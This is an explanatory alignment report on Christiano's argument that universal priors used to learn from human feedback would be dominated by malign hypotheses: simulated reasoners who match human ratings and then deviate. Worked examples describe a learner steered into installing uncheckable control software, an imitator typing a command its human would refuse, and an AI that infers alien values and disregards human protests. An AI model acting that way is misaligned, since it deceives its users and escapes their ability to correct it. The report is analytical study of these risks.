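# Malign hypotheses in universal priors used to learn from human feedback

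## Universal priors and how they would be used to learn from human feedback

A universal prior is a probability distribution over strings of data. It gives some weight to every computable explanation of a string, and more weight to explanations with shorter programs. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964 as a general method of prediction, and many writers call it the Solomonoff prior. It is now a common idealisation of learning, used to describe what a reasoner with unlimited computing power would conclude from its data. To get AI systems to do what humans want, some people have considered using such a prior to learn from human ratings, choices, corrections and demonstrations.

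Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and others argue that using a universal prior to learn from human feedback would go wrong. Some programs in the prior compute whole worlds. Those worlds may have inhabitants with reasons to match the human data for a while in order to influence whoever relies on the predictions. Whether the argument works depends largely on how many bits it takes to write various programs, and understanding that requires the definition of the prior.

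### Programs, weights and predictions

A program here is a finite string of bits that a computer reads as instructions. The computer must be universal, meaning it can imitate any other computer when given a suitable program. The universal computer used to determine program lengths is called the reference machine. Python can informally stand in for it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares a two-line Python loop that prints zeros forever with a longer program that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones. After ten zeros, both programs fit the data perfectly, but the loop gets more weight because it is shorter, so another zero is the better prediction.

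Write U for the reference machine and x for the data so far. The universal prior gives x the probability

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all minimal programs p that make U print a string beginning with x.

"Minimal" means that the program stops working if bits are removed from its end, which keeps copies with useless padding from being counted separately. The output usually continues past x.

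*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains the weights in terms of coin flips. Suppose we toss a fair coin for each bit and feed the results to the reference machine as a program. The chance that the tosses spell out a given 20-bit program is 2^(−20). M(x) is the chance that such random input makes the machine print something that starts with x. Nobody has to add a preference for simplicity by hand, because short programs are more likely to come up by chance.

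The predicted probability that symbol a follows x is M(xa)/M(x). This is the weight on programs that print x followed by a, divided by the weight on all programs that print x.

Suppose a 20-bit program and a 30-bit program have both printed the data so far, and every other program has printed something wrong. Their weights are 2^(−20) and 2^(−30), roughly one in a million and one in a billion, so the odds are 2^10, or 1024 to 1, in favour of the 20-bit program. These odds don't change as long as both programs print the same symbols, however much data there is.

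Suppose the 20-bit program prints a 1 next and the 30-bit program prints a 0. The prior predicts a 1 with probability 1024/1025, about 99.9%. Once the next bit arrives, the program that got it wrong drops out of the sum for good. If the bit is a 0, the 30-bit program goes from holding less than a thousandth of the weight to holding all of it.

Human feedback is noisy. The same person may give the same answer three stars on Monday and four on Friday, and a program that prints the exact ratings needs extra bits to encode such inconsistencies. An equivalent form of the prior handles this noise better. It mixes probabilistic sources, which are computable rules that assign probabilities to strings, and weights each source by 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that specifies the source on the reference machine (its Kolmogorov complexity). Rathmanner and Hutter note that this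 mixture agrees with M up to a constant factor. With this form, one unexpected rating no longer eliminates a source. If one source gave the observed rating a probability of 1/2 and another gave it 1/8, the odds shift by a factor of four, or two bits, towards the first source.

All of these lengths depend on the reference machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so changing the machine adds at most the length of that program to any K. The difference mostly stops mattering with enough data, but a 100-bit translator can change the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of 2^100. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1. They treat such machines as pathological and assume a "natural" one, while admitting that no rigorous definition of "natural" exists. Neth is more critical, noting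 that a machine on which "ten zeros, then ones" is simpler than "all zeros" is just as universal as any other, and that nothing in the theory rules it out.

### The loss bound

The main selling point of the universal prior is a guarantee, and the proof is short. M is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them. For every computable source μ and every string x, then,

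M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) · μ(x),

where K is the description length of μ. (Depending on which form of the prior one starts from, a constant factor that does not depend on the data may come in.) The name for this property is dominance. Whatever probability the true source gives to the data, the universal prior gives at least a fixed fraction of it.

Next, score predictions by log loss. A predictor that gave probability q to the symbol that actually came up loses −log₂ q bits: nothing if it was certain, 1 bit if it gave one half, about 10 bits if it gave one in a thousand. The successive conditional probabilities multiply together to give M(x), so the losses add up to −log₂ M(x). Take logarithms on both sides of the dominance inequality:

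−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K.

The left side is the total loss of the universal prior, and the first term on the right is the total loss of someone who knew the true source from the start. The difference is at most K bits, however long the data. In *Solomonoff Induction*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) proves the general version, that a Bayesian mixture's total loss never exceeds that of any of its members by more than minus the logarithm of that member's starting weight. This holds on every sequence, not just on average.

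Suppose the 30-bit program was right in the two-program case. By the time the programs disagree, the prior has lost just under 20 bits in narrowing the field to those two. Predicting the true symbol then adds just over 10 bits, since the prior gave it a probability of 1/1025. The total loss is exactly 30 bits, the length of the correct program.

In a more realistic example, a source has a 1,000-bit description and produces a million thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The excess loss then averages at most a thousandth of a bit per rating. If the source is deterministic, Rathmanner and Hutter also show that the total probability the prior puts on wrong symbols is at most K times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 693 here. These bounds don't determine when the errors occur or how much harm each one does.

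### Why use it for human feedback

Most work on learning from people starts with a far smaller set of hypotheses than a universal prior covers. In a typical set-up, used in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025), the user's preferences correspond to one reward function (a rule that scores behaviour) in a fixed family with adjustable parameters, and the learner has to find the parameters. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robotics paper, notes that reward learning typically treats the teacher as optimal or as optimal plus noise, although real human input is "routinely suboptimal". Some of the robots it cites flag cases where none of their hypotheses can account for what the human did.

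If the truth lies outside the family, more data does not help much, because the learner settles on the least bad member and grows confident in it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with a toy problem of learning a function on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, after seeing that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess sends every number to itself, but a certain cubic polynomial fits the three points equally well and sends 0 to 9. The first function belongs to a family of 361 straight lines, and the second to a family of 361 cubics. Both families are small, which protects against overfitting, but a learner that starts with the wrong one will fit most samples badly, and the theory of small families provides no way to choose between them.

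Choosing a model is harder still with human raters. A model of "fixed tastes plus random slips" cannot represent someone who prefers long answers without noticing it, or who rates more harshly when tired. A designer can add those two quirks but will still miss many others.

With a universal prior, the designer doesn't have to choose a hypothesis class, because the class "already contains any reasonable hypothesis", as Rathmanner and Hutter put it. If someone thinks of a new theory of the rater halfway through, it has had its weight of 2^(−K) from the start, and the old data count for or against it as usual. The class includes the tired rater and every other computable rater. It also includes a great many hypotheses that no designer would have chosen to include, and Christiano's argument starts from that fact.

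### Three uses of a feedback record

The feedback record is the string of ratings, choices, corrections or demonstrations that the learner conditions on. A designer could use it in at least three ways.

The most familiar way to use a universal prior here is to predict ratings. The record holds pairs of items and scores, the learner predicts the score a human would give to a new item, and another part of the system searches for items with high predicted scores. Current practice is similar. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind the method, describes how developers first estimate a reward model from people's preferences and then train a system to score well on it. A universal prior would replace the reward model. The review also notes that fitting existing labels well is not enough, because the optimiser searches for unusual outputs, where the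 predictions are based on little data.

Imitation learning doesn't use scores. The learner has a record of what a person did in each situation, and does what the person would probably do next. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) study this approach in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They assume almost nothing about the demonstrator except that the demonstrator's way of acting is on some countable list. In their leading example, the list contains every program that computes a way of acting, each with a prior weight proportional to 2^(−length). The imitator updates the weights whenever the human acts. Since the imitator's own actions change what happens next, a single bad prediction can lead it into situations that the demonstrator would never have reached.

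The most ambitious use is to infer the values behind the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, list reasons to prefer this to imitation: a system may have to outperform humans, work in new environments, or be interpretable. But the record doesn't contain values, so the learner has to split behaviour into a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns wants into actions). If the planner can be anything, any reward function can fit the behaviour. Someone who takes the stairs every morning may like exercise and plan sensibly, or may hate exercise and plan perversely, and the record would be the same either way. So a universal prior could predict behaviour very well and still leave the values undetermined.

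Christiano (2011) raised a related worry in *Hazards for formal specifications* about defining a person mathematically as the simplest explanation of their behaviour. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of the behaviour will consist mostly of that description, and the designers will have learned nothing about the person separately from the universe.

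The same feature affects ratings and imitation. A feedback record is a tiny part of the world, a few numbers in a file, and a program has to print exactly those numbers. Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* makes the general point that a hypothesis about someone's observations must describe both the universe and the observer's place in it. Each description takes bits, and for a simple universe with a great many places in it, specifying the observer's place could easily take more bits than describing the universe.

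### An idealisation nobody can run

The universal prior is uncomputable. Computing M(x) requires knowing which programs print x, but some programs run forever without printing their next symbol, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. One can run all programs in parallel and add their weights as the outputs arrive. This approximates M(x) from below, but one cannot tell how large the remaining error is. The predictions are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such sums. Sterkenburg proves that they cannot even be approximated from below, and the best available estimates may rise and fall before they settle.

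No computable predictor can have the universal guarantee, by an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, we can build a string by computing the predictor's probabilities for the next bit at each step and adding a bit to which it gives at most one half. The predictor loses at least one bit at every step on this string, for ever. But the string is computable, because the predictor is, so the universal prior would lose only a bounded number of bits on it. Christiano's argument therefore concerns an idealisation in the first instance, and whether it carries over to computable learners is a separate question.

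Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method. Such a method would have to be usable and do as well as any other usable method, and nothing satisfies both demands. He also rejects the fallback of treating the universal prior as a "gold standard" for real systems to approximate. Any computable learner counts as an approximation for a suitable choice of reference machine, and no computable learner has the guarantee that made the ideal attractive. The advice to approximate the prior then amounts to something like "include as many hypotheses as possible".

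Ebtekar and colleagues defend the universal prior as an ideal. They give the reference machine access to all the information the learner already has, which is a principled way to choose the machine. They prove that another predictor can beat the resulting prior only to the extent that the predictor's code already contains information about the data. They also see some evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate this kind of induction.

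Christiano's argument is about what would happen if a learner used such a prior, so it assumes less than either side of this dispute. Dominance and the weights hold whether or not anyone can justify the prior as the right one. Sterkenburg's objection about the choice of machine is harder to set aside, because the argument compares program lengths, and a claim that one program is 50 bits shorter than another means little until someone specifies the machine.

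## What a malign hypothesis is

Suppose a learner has ten thousand star ratings that one woman gave to summaries of news articles, and uses a universal prior to predict her next rating. One program that fits the record is the intended model, which models the woman and how her clicks end up in a file. Another program that fits might compute a different world with very simple laws. Given enough time, life evolves there, and some of the inhabitants take up physics and computing. They realise that people in other worlds may use universal priors to make decisions, and that a program computing their own world would most naturally read its output from one particular spot. They simulate other worlds, find the woman, and write her ten thousand ratings at that spot. When they reach a new summary that she would give one star, they write a five instead, because they would gain something if the learner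 predicted five stars.

A malign hypothesis is a program that computes a world in which agents with preferences arise and make the program's output match the data in order to influence whoever uses the prior. This report calls these agents simulated reasoners. Most of the literature calls them "consequentialists", meaning only that they have preferences and act on them. The output channel is the rule for reading the program's output off that world, and might be as simple as "report the state of this cell every thousand steps". The deviation is the point at which the program stops matching the intended model and gives the prediction that its reasoners want the learner to believe.

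The definition has to mention the aim because the intended model also contains a reasoner with preferences, the woman rating summaries, and the model's output depends on what she decides. But she isn't trying to steer someone who uses a universal prior. A hypothesis can be malign even if the inhabitants of the other world aren't cruel, as long as they want something that the learner's users don't.

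Predicting the data correctly is no evidence of good intentions. Ten thousand correct ratings show that whoever wrote them is good at predicting ratings, but an honest predictor and a patient schemer would have written the same ones. *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, by the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, gives a similar example. An agent wants to send a rocket to Neptune and asks a simulated alien civilisation for a design. The aliens have good reason to design a rocket that reaches Neptune, but it may also carry robots programmed to pursue the aliens' own goals.

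People also call the prior itself malign, but by different standards. A commenter on Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) proposes a strict definition. An agent M, which has different goals from the learner and could exist in a much simpler world, is malign if the learner ends up giving the real world less probability than a world where M simulates all of the learner's observations in order to invade its prior. By a looser standard, malign hypotheses need only enough weight to change predictions that matter. If they hold a tenth of the weight and all predict a five where the woman would give a one, the expected rating rises from 1 to 1.4. Whether that does harm depends on what the learner's users do with the rating.

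### The argument in five premises

It isn't news that malign hypotheses exist somewhere in the universal prior, since every program does. A program with a trillionth of the weight can do very little. Christiano's claim is that malign hypotheses would have a great deal of weight, and the argument for it has five premises:

1. Some short programs compute whole worlds in which reasoners with preferences arise.
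2. Some of these reasoners want to influence people who use a universal prior, and are willing to spend resources on it.
3. They can work out which output channels a program would be likely to use, and can control what appears there.
4. The total weight of the programs they control rivals or exceeds the weight of the intended model.
5. They match the data until a deviation pays, and then they deviate.

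If all five premises hold, simulated reasoners would largely determine some of the learner's predictions, and these would tend to be the important ones. The premises are conjectures that their defenders have argued for informally, and later sections test them.

A sceptic could accept the first three premises and still see no danger, because they establish only that malign hypotheses exist, not how much weight they have. The main crux is therefore premise 4, which compares their weight with that of the intended model. Because the comparison is relative, malign hypotheses don't have to be short in absolute terms. If the intended model needs a great many bits to pick out one woman and one file, a rival can use that many bits for something else and still match its weight.

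Without premise 5, malign hypotheses could have a lot of weight and do no harm, because reasoners who copied the woman's ratings forever would be a strange but good predictor. The loss bound doesn't rule out a deviation. If malign hypotheses have 1,000 times the weight of the intended model and all deviate at once, the learner loses about 10 bits when the true rating comes in, which a bound of several thousand bits easily allows, even if that rating was the only one that mattered.

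### From 2011 to 2020

Christiano had part of the argument by December 2011, when it already concerned specifying humans and the weak point was already the reliance on simplicity. *Hazards for formal specifications* discusses defining a person as the simplest explanation of their behaviour, and considers what happens if someone with far greater resources is simulating that person. The simulators could change the person's surroundings to control what the definition picks out, without anyone inside the simulation noticing. Agents who realised that others were trying to specify their behaviour could also deliberately change it.

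*Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (Yudkowsky, last edited March 2016) describes a related attack. A distant superintelligence simulates so many copies of an AI that the AI's most likely explanation for its experiences is that it is one of the copies. If the AI is supposed to serve whoever is typing at its keyboard, the superintelligence can then change who the AI thinks that most likely is. Yudkowsky notes that the harm comes from the AI's model of the superintelligence, so an AI that never thinks about distant superintelligences is safe from this attack. He credits Christiano with noticing the attack and Rolf Nelson with a less general suggestion.

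The learner in Christiano's *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016) can't avoid the problem that way. It only adds up the weights of programs, without thinking about superintelligences or anything else, and the scheming happens inside some of the programs. In Christiano's scenario, people attach a camera to an AI, condition the universal prior on the bits from the camera, and use the predictions for decisions with a lot of money at stake. A program that models the camera directly needs many bits to locate it, as it would for any observer, and more to describe how it turns light into data. Simulated reasoners first have to gain weight in the parts of the prior that people use for important decisions. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), quotes Christiano's phrase for this step, "getting our foot in the door". The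 reasoners then give up some of that weight to make a false prediction. Christiano suspected that some would keep predicting honestly forever but that most would have an agenda, and thought that they probably made up the largest part of the prior wherever someone used it for a meaningful decision.

Taylor soon changed the scenario from cameras back to people. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, the learner has to predict what a human will write after thinking for a year in a sealed room. The users want the human's conclusions without waiting a year for them, so they may well act on the prediction before anyone can check it.

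The argument had reached the academic literature by 2018, when Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* gave it a few sentences in a list of less obvious problems. The review calls the argument "somewhat intricate" and leaves open whether it would affect any practical agent. It compares the problem to aggressive memes, which spread through human minds and distort people's reasoning. Hutter also co-wrote the treatise that the previous section drew on for the case in favour of universal priors.

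*Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists ten posts on the subject from 2018 to 2025. One of them, from July 2018, reduces the argument to the premise that, for some strings, a program that simulates a reasoner who decides to output the string is easier to specify than the program we intended. Those strings then get most of their probability from the program that simulates the reasoner. This version doesn't require the reasoner to evolve in an alien world, but it also doesn't show that the feedback record of some actual human is one of those strings, which is the hard part.

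The most widely used explanation is probably Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). It begins with an invented programming language called python^10, in which the programmer has to type every letter and digit ten times, except inside quotation marks. Printing "Hello, world!" takes 67 characters, 50 of them for the word "print". But Python's exec function runs quoted text as code, so the programmer can type "exec" in 40 characters and put an ordinary Python program between the quotation marks. That takes 66 characters, one fewer than the direct version. A program with a thousand letters would take about 10,000 characters directly and a little over 1,000 through exec.

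So nearly all of the shortest programs in python^10 are Python programs in a thin wrapper. Xu concludes that if python^10 had a security feature that Python lacked, the feature would protect almost nothing, because the shortest program for nearly any task would call exec and run in plain Python.

Xu then considers using the universal prior to predict what a person will type next, and lists four kinds of program that could make the prediction. The first simulates the person and their immediate surroundings, the second simulates the whole Earth, and the third simulates the universe from its beginning and looks up what the person types. The fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and prints what the person types in their simulation.

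Running time doesn't count against any of these programs. "Run for 10^100 steps" is a shorter instruction than "run for" followed by an arbitrary fifty-digit number of steps, even though it takes vastly longer to carry out. Xu therefore expects the program for the whole universe to be shorter than the program for the Earth, since the universe may have started in a simple state, while describing the Earth at any given moment takes an enormous amount of detail. It still takes many bits to locate the right person's typing in a whole universe. If the other universe has simpler laws than ours, and it takes few bits to point to the right part of its inhabitants' simulation, the roundabout program could be the shortest of all, just as the route through exec was in python^10. Its predictions would be accurate until the inhabitants changed something in their simulation.

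The analogy shows that the shortest program for a task can work indirectly, but not that this is true of predicting a human. Python's designers deliberately put exec into the language and gave it a short name, and nobody has done the same for alien simulations of Earth. Xu makes a similar point about the universal prior, where the answer depends on the properties of the other universe, and describes the argument as closer to "there exists" than to "for all". Even if most simulated civilisations were too complicated or not interested, one that is simple enough and wants to influence our world would be sufficient.

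### Neighbouring cases

A malign hypothesis is a program in the prior, so it can cause trouble even when every rating in the record is sincere. This problem is easy to confuse with that of a dishonest rater. Suppose a publisher pays the woman to give its articles five stars. The record then misrepresents her opinions, and the intended model, which models her as she is, including the bribe, correctly predicts more misleading ratings. The designers could fix this by finding a more honest rater, but that wouldn't help with a malign hypothesis.

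An honest model can also be wrong. A program that treats the woman's tastes as fixed will make mistakes whenever she is tired, no matter who uses the predictions or why. These mistakes recur, and each one lowers the program's weight. A malign hypothesis instead makes errors where its reasoners expect to gain from them, and it may make only one, after years of perfect predictions.

Malign hypotheses are also related to the worry that training could produce an optimiser with goals of its own, which performs well only as long as doing so serves those goals. Christiano's *Open question* (2018) uses the word "daemon" for both such an optimiser and a malign hypothesis. But a malign hypothesis's program is in the prior from the start rather than built by training, and its reasoners evolved in their own world.

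The remaining case is a program with a hard-coded switch. It consists of the intended model plus an instruction such as "from rating 734,218 onwards, print five stars". Like a malign hypothesis, this program matches the data and then predicts wrongly, but it contains no agent pursuing a goal. The most common quick objection to the whole argument comes from this case.

### Whether malign programs must be longer

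The objection is that a program that predicts well and then turns malign must be longer than one that simply predicts well, because it also has to describe the turn. Deleting that part would leave a shorter program that fits the data equally well, so honest programs should always dominate.

This is correct for hard-coded switches. Specifying one arbitrary position among the first million ratings takes about 20 bits, so the intended model with such a switch is about a million times less likely under the prior than the intended model without it. Describing what to print after the switch takes additional bits.

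Xu replies that the program of a malign hypothesis has no malign line to delete. The program contains the laws of a world, its starting state and an output channel, but nothing about ratings or when to start lying. The world's inhabitants decide that, and their decision follows from the laws and the starting state, just as someone's decision to quit their job in March follows from physics without being an extra law.

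Wei Dai, in a comment that Wyeth quotes, writes out the lengths. Suppose for simplicity that our world and the simulators' world have the same laws. Let P stand for the laws, IC for a world's starting conditions, and Ptr for a pointer that says where in the world to find the output. Then, with K for description length as before:

intended model: K(P) + K(IC of our world, given P) + K(Ptr to the real Earth)

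malign hypothesis: K(P) + K(IC of the simulators' world, given P) + K(Ptr to one of their simulations)

Both sums have the same three parts, and neither includes a term for a switch. The simulators' computers, their interest in our world and their plan to interfere with it all develop from the starting conditions. In Wei Dai's version, there could be a trillion simulations, each with about as much weight as the real Earth.

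These sums also show why the objection's comparison is wrong. Removing the malice from the malign hypothesis would produce a longer program, which describes the same alien world with an added rule that forces its inhabitants to be honest. The intended model is a separate program with its own starting conditions and its own pointer, so we have to compare it with the malign hypothesis to find out which is shorter.

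Christiano gives a stronger version of the objection in *Open question*. If a daemon uses complicated reasoning to conclude that it should predict well, replacing that reasoning with a fixed "yes" would give a smaller predictor that could never decide otherwise. Christiano finds this plausible for circuits, where every step of a calculation needs its own hardware, so removing the reasoning saves hardware. Christiano suspects that the smallest circuit for a given problem contains no daemons, but poses this as an open question.

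The universal prior penalizes a program's length, not its running time. A few lines of code can run for a trillion years, so the inhabitants' reasoning adds nothing to the length of the program. Removing that reasoning could even make the program longer. The inhabitants learned what the woman would say by thinking and running simulations, and a program that skips those steps has to get the information another way, for instance by modelling her directly. That leads back to the intended model and its long pointer. Christiano is "pretty convinced" that daemons are a real problem for universal priors, and attributes the problem to "too much compute".

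Still, the inhabitants' decision carries some penalty in bits. In the 2016 post, Christiano allows that perhaps only one civilisation in a thousand would try to influence the prior, which reduces the combined weight of the malign hypotheses by a factor of a thousand, or about 10 bits. Wyeth adds that fully describing a simulated Earth includes describing when the simulators interfere. If they run many copies of our world and interfere with each at a different time, the pointer has to specify which copy to read, which adds back some of the bits needed to specify the switch.

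Wyeth also points out that the reasoners have to evolve. If a program had to define intelligence, a shorter program could use the same definition to find the intelligent beings in our own world, without the aliens.

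## How a malign hypothesis would act through a model of human feedback

If malign hypotheses hold a sizeable share of the weight, their simulated reasoners' influence depends on how the designers turn the learner's output into actions. The reasoners could exploit the learner in different ways depending on whether it predicts ratings, imitates someone or infers that person's values.

### Ratings of plans

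Suppose a city uses a learner to help manage its water supply. A panel of residents has rated 20,000 earlier plans from 0 to 100. Every month a program generates a thousand new plans, the learner predicts the panel's rating of each one, and the city carries out the plan with the highest predicted rating. The panel rates that plan afterwards.

For years the malign hypotheses match the intended model on every rating. Then a plan comes up that the simulated reasoners want the city to carry out, perhaps because it installs control software that nobody in the city can check. The panel would rate this plan 5, but the malign hypotheses predict 100.

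If the malign hypotheses hold a share w of the weight and the intended model holds the rest, the bad plan's average predicted rating is

5(1 − w) + 100w.

Suppose the panel would give the best of the other plans a 90. If the malign hypotheses also predict 90 for that plan, the bad plan ranks first only when w is above 89%. But the reasoners can instead predict 0 for every plan except their own. The predicted rating of the best other plan then falls to 90(1 − w), and a w of 46% is enough for the bad plan to rank first.

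The reasoners need far less weight if they promote a plan that accomplishes the task nearly as well as the best one and also serves their own goals, like the rocket that reaches Neptune with the aliens' robots on board. If the panel would rate such a plan 88, the same calculation shows that 2% of the weight would be enough to change which plan is chosen.

All of this assumes that ratings stop at 100. On a scale with no upper limit, malign hypotheses with a millionth of the total weight could predict a rating of a billion and add a thousand points to the average. Almost any weight would be enough to raise the average this way, so a designer would at least want to cap the scale.

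Most of these false predictions can't be checked against the record. The city carries out one plan in a thousand, and the panel never rates the other 999, so the malign hypotheses lose no weight by predicting 0 for the good plans. Predicting 100 for the bad plan is riskier, since the panel's real rating may later remove most of their weight, but the software will already be running by then.

### One action by an imitator

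An imitator doesn't search for the highest score, so exaggeration is no use against it. The reasoners have to change the learner's prediction of what the person would do.

Suppose the learner is trained on 50,000 commands that a system administrator typed at work, and now does the job on the administrator's days off. It samples each command from its predicted probabilities. Nearly all the steps are routine, and the malign hypotheses predict them correctly. But one night, a command could install a program that the administrator would have refused to install. If malign hypotheses with 1% of the weight all predict that command, the learner types it with a probability of about 1%. If the learner instead always takes the most probable action, malign hypotheses with 1% of the weight have no effect when the administrator's real choice is clear, but with 60% of the weight they make the learner type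 the command every time.

A malign hypothesis may lose no weight when an attempt fails. If an imitator updates its weights only when the human acts, the steps it takes alone do not change them. Malign hypotheses could make an attempt at each of a hundred such steps, and with a 1% chance of success each time, they would succeed at least once with a probability of about 63%. If the administrator entered the command at one of those steps instead, the real command would go into the record and the malign hypotheses would lose weight.

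Longer outputs give the reasoners more room for manipulation. In Taylor's sealed-room example, the prediction is a whole message, and *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests that the aliens could choose a manipulative message that lets them take over the users' system. Instead of writing it from scratch, they might slightly change what the person reads in the tenth month of a simulation like the one in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The resulting message could still have the real person's style and most of their arguments.

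### The muman

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, pointed out in a comment on Taylor's post that if aliens can corrupt an AI's predictions about its human teacher, they can also corrupt the utility function that the AI infers from the teacher's behaviour. (A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much someone wants it.) Taylor agreed that inferring values this way doesn't solve the problem and "just bumps it to another level".

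Kosoy gives another example, from an exchange with Christiano, in which no prediction has to go wrong. An alien superintelligence called Mu simulates an AI and its surroundings. The AI watches what looks like a human and tries to work out what the human wants. But the figure is a "muman", a being that has Mu's values and pretends to be human in order to take over the inference.

On the intended hypothesis, the woman who rates news summaries is a person on Earth who likes short, accurate summaries and wants roughly what people want. On the muman hypothesis, a being in Mu's simulation gives exactly the same ratings, because it knows that the learner will adopt its values and that a human would rate this way. The muman can keep doing this for as long as ratings are recorded, so both hypotheses give every rating the same probability, and the ratings can never change the odds between them.

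This changes the fifth premise of the argument, because the human never has to deviate. The reasoners want the learner to be wrong about what the person wants, and the answer never appears in the data.

Suppose the muman hypothesis is 10 bits ahead, for odds of 1024 to 1, and the AI maximises the average of the two utility functions, weighted by probability. It can do something useful for humans, worth 10 on the woman's utility function and 0 on Mu's, or build something for Mu, worth −100 to her and 1 to Mu. The useful option has an expected value of about 0.01 and the one for Mu about 0.9, so the AI builds the thing for Mu. It would do the same at any odds above 110 to 1, so a lead of 7 bits would be enough. These numbers depend on how the designers put the two utility functions on one scale, which the ratings don't determine. If Mu's utilities were in the thousands and the woman's in the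 tens, much lower odds would be enough.

Kosoy's example also assumes a step that an actual attack would need. Programs in a universal prior only print data, so a learner of values needs an additional rule for locating "the person giving the feedback" inside a program and working out what that person wants. In a malign program, this rule might locate an accurate simulation of the woman, with her ordinary human values, whose ratings the simulators copy out. The learner would then get her values right despite having a false picture of the world. The attack works only if the rule locates something that shares Mu's values. Simulators who knew the rule could design their simulation to make this happen, but how easily they could do so depends on the details of the rule, which nobody has written down.

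### Wrong predictions and wrong conclusions

The loss bound covers only predictions, so it offers no protection against bad actions. A learner that believed in the muman could satisfy the bound by predicting every future rating as well as the intended model does, and still be completely wrong about what to do with its power.

Taylor raised the underlying difficulty in a separate discussion with Kosoy about whether AI systems should infer values at all. Designers can test short-term predictions of human behaviour against what people do, so they will usually notice if their model of people is somewhat wrong. They have no such test for a procedure that extracts someone's values, so Taylor thought they would "pretty much have to solve cognitive science on the first go".

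Human protests wouldn't correct the error once the AI starts acting on its conclusion. If people saw it building something strange and told it to stop, their protests wouldn't change the odds of the muman hypothesis, which predicts that a being pretending to be human would protest exactly as a human would. Orders to stop would still work if the AI's designers had made it obey them whatever it believed about the speaker's values, but not if the AI treated them only as further evidence about those values.

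### The same gap without an adversary

Values are hard to infer from behaviour even if there are no aliens, and it is easy to mistake that difficulty for this one. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* starts by giving the learner more than any feedback record could, namely complete knowledge of what the person would do in every situation. Even then, Armstrong and Mindermann can construct three ways of splitting the behaviour into a reward function and a planner that always fit:

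- The person wants nothing, and the planner just produces the observed behaviour.
- The person gets a reward for each action they in fact take, and the planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a penalty for each action they in fact take, and the planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out these three splits. Each takes little more to describe than the behaviour itself, and every split that fits has to contain the behaviour in some form, so the three are among the simplest splits in any reasonable programming language. The split that a sensible observer would choose is probably more complicated. It also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite of everything they seem to want and plans backwards. An AI that picked the mirror image would try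 to give people the reverse of what they value.

The wrong answers follow from the mathematics without anyone arranging them, and they serve someone's purposes only by accident. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about how people plan or what they want that can't be learned from observation alone. One example might be that people usually choose actions that serve their goals better than random actions would.

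Such an assumption wouldn't exclude the muman, which plans well. It wants to bring about Mu's goals, believes that looking human will achieve this, and acts accordingly. Complete knowledge of behaviour would probably expose it, because there must be some situation in which the muman would stop pretending and act differently from a real human, such as one where it had nothing left to gain from the AI. So what would help with the muman would not help with the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and vice versa. A learner with an ordinary feedback record has both problems.

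Kosoy is fairly optimistic about the problem without an adversary. If humans met a cooperative alien species with unfamiliar values and biases, Kosoy expects that enough brilliant people, given enough study, would come to understand what the aliens want. If so, it should be possible to specify the process mathematically and automate it, much as Solomonoff's theory did for discovering physical laws. Christiano was less sure that there is a single utility function to find, since people may consist of competing processes or have preferences that change as they think about them. Kosoy's example also assumes that the aliens cooperate fully, whereas a muman only appears to cooperate.

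### Acting as if the simulation weren't there

Kosoy introduced the muman to answer Christiano's defence that an AI could believe it is probably in a simulation and still behave as if it weren't. That defence relied on updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy by its overall consequences everywhere a copy of the agent would follow it.

Suppose an AI thinks there is a 99.9% chance that Mu is simulating it. If it is outside the simulation, one of its options would save a million people. If it is inside, the best it can do is please Mu and get something worth one life. Trying to save the million people has an expected value of 1,000 lives, against just under one life for pleasing Mu, so the AI should act as if it is outside.

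Kosoy accepted this reasoning, and thought that ordinary expected utility gives the same answer without any special decision theory, as long as much less is at stake inside the simulations than outside. But an AI that is still learning its utility function can't compare the stakes, because it doesn't yet know what is valuable. Under the muman hypothesis, Mu's values are the ones that count, and by those values the choice inside the simulation could matter enormously.

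Taylor found the same circularity when considering whether to give more weight to versions of Earth that have more influence over the universe. To measure influence, the designers must know in advance which parts of the universe matter. If they choose wrongly, aliens could give their fake Earths control over a worthless region that the measure counts as important. Kosoy replied that nobody needs to define the measure by hand if the agent has the correct utility function, which leads back to the problem of learning that function from a teacher.

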